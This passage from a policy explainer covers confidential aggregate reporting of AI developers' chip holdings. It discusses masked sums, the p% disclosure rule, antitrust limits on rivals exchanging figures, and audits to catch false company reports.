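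Developers could instead divide the information between two organisations. Each developer would send its masked figure to a university and the mask to a regulator. Both organisations would add up what they received, and subtracting the regulator's sum from the university's would give the combined total. The method would still work if a developer dropped out, but the two organisations could recover every developer's figure by pooling their data.

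### When the total gives a company away

No mask can stop a developer from subtracting its own figure from the published total. When B subtracts its 300,000 chips from the million, it learns that A and C have 700,000 together. A can therefore have at most 700,000, which is only 17% more than its actual count.

Official statisticians face the same problem when they publish totals for industries with few companies. sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on the subject, recommends the "p% rule". If X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the next largest, statisticians withhold the total when:

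X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the combined contribution of all but the two largest companies, which is also the amount by which the second-largest company would overestimate the largest company's contribution. In the example, this is C's 100,000 chips. If p is 10, the regulator can publish the total, because 100,000 is more than 60,000 (10% of A's chips). If p is 20, it must withhold the total, because 100,000 is less than 120,000 (20% of A's chips).

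The handbook says p itself must be kept secret. If B knew that the regulator used 10%, it could infer from the total's publication that C had at least a tenth as many chips as A. The 700,000 chips would then be at least 1.1 times A's fleet, so A could have no more than about 636,000, and B's estimate would be only 6% too high.

The rule also assumes that B knows nothing else about C, but analysts publish estimates of how many chips developers have. If B believed an estimate that C had between 80,000 and 150,000 chips, it could infer that A had between 550,000 and 620,000. A regulator would therefore need a larger p for AI developers than for companies that outsiders know less about.

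A total for five developers of similar size would be fairly safe, but a breakdown by type of work might not be. Suppose three developers use 40 million, 8 million and 2 million chip-hours for safety in a quarter. Only 2 million hours come from outside the two largest developers, which is less than 10% of the largest developer's 40 million, so the regulator should withhold the safety total. It must also withhold another category, because readers could otherwise find the safety figure by subtracting the published categories from the total for all work.

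Totals also reveal more when a regulator publishes them repeatedly. If a sixth developer joins the scheme and the combined fleet rises from 5 million to 5.8 million chips in a month, most of the increase probably belongs to the newcomer. A cloud company that supplies several developers poses a further problem, because it could subtract all of their figures from the total.

Hidden summation makes the p% rule harder to apply, because the regulator needs to know the two largest contributions and the masks conceal them. More complex forms of multiparty computation can compare the hidden figures and release the total only if it passes the rule. Otherwise, the regulator would have to collect the individual figures in confidence, as the EU does for data centres.

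### Why rivals cannot simply exchange figures

Developers might want to see one another's figures, for example to check that everyone is slowing down. But a company that knows how much compute its rivals have for their next models may decide it doesn't need to hurry. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

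Holland & Knight says that an agreement to slow AI development, for instance by limiting training compute, could count as an agreement to restrict output. Courts condemn the plainest agreements of this kind without weighing their benefits, so a good safety reason might not make one legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Sharing figures without agreeing to slow down is less serious, but it can make a secret agreement easier to reach and enforce. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has acknowledged that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

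US authorities used to have guidance, written for health care in 1993 and revised in 1996, on how companies could share information with little legal risk. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* lists the conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%, and could not let readers identify any provider's data.

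These conditions are much stricter than the p% rule for an industry with a few large companies:

| Chips held by each developer, in thousands | p% rule with p at 10 | At least five developers, none above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 300, 100 | Publish | Fails both conditions |
| 500, 490, 10 | Withhold | Fails both conditions |
| 300, 250, 200, 130, 120 | Publish | Fails, because the largest has 30% |
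| 240, 220, 200, 180, 160 | Publish | Passes |

The three-month delay would matter more for AI than for hospital wages, because a fleet that triples every year grows by nearly a third in three months. An old figure would therefore be less useful both to rivals and to a government tracking the industry's growth.

The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed. According to JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*, the withdrawals left it unclear how the two agencies would treat such exchanges. The Justice Department thought the old conditions understated the risks of sharing sensitive information, JD Supra reports, and did not replace them. The withdrawal did not make every exchange illegal, but companies can no longer rely on the old conditions for legal protection.

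A government that collects the figures under its own legal powers avoids most of this difficulty, because the developers do not have to exchange or agree on anything. A trade body would be in a weaker position. Even if it used masks and never saw any individual company's figure, the authorities could still object if the published total helped its members coordinate.

### False figures in a hidden sum

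The masks cancel whether or not the figures are true. If A enters 400,000 chips instead of 600,000, the published total is 800,000, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Proofs that a hidden sum is below a limit have the same weakness.

Hiding the inputs also means that no statistician can question a suspicious entry, such as a sudden drop in A's chips from 590,000 to 400,000. The software can reject an impossible entry, such as a negative number, and could test for large changes if its designers had planned for it, but it cannot detect a false entry that is plausible.

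The most direct remedy is to check each figure before masking it. An auditor could compare company A's chip count with its invoices and data-centre records, then sign the count electronically. If the software accepted only signed figures, A would have to deceive the auditor to submit a false count. The regulator would still not see A's count.

Cloud companies and chip sellers could use masks to compute a separate total of the chips they had supplied to the same developers. If the suppliers' total was one million and the developers' was 800,000, someone had probably left out 200,000 chips. The comparison would not show who, so auditors would have to examine each developer. It could also miss errors that cancel out, such as one developer reporting 100,000 chips too many and another 100,000 too few.

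The Boston Women's Workforce Council compared its result with public statistics. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) says the council was surprised that its members' data showed a pay gap of 30 cents when the US Department of Labor reported 22. Employers that wanted to look better would have made the gap smaller, so the difference is not good evidence of false figures. It does show why a comparison needs two totals that cover the same people and count pay the same way.

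Journalists have built a similar check on Europe's data centres. For Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, reporters and their partners used planning documents, operators' statements and satellite images to estimate the energy use of about 2,900 active and planned sites. Anyone could add up the estimates for a country's active sites and compare the result with the register's total. The authorities could run a better check by comparing each operator's report with its electricity bills.

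Outside estimates can be more accurate for a combined total than for one company. If an analyst's estimate for each of five equally large developers could be wrong by 30% either way, and the errors were independent, the margin of error for the total would be about 13%. In practice, analysts often use the same assumptions about chip prices and power use for every developer, so the improvement would be smaller. Even with a 13% margin, analysts could not tell from the total that one developer had hidden half its chips, because that would lower the total by only 10%.

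Random audits could discourage this kind of lie. Each developer would give the regulator a cryptographic commitment to its chip count before the calculation. The regulator would then pick one developer at random, and an auditor would check that developer's figure in full. With five developers, one that lied every quarter would have a 20% chance of being audited each time and an 83% chance of being audited at least once in two years.
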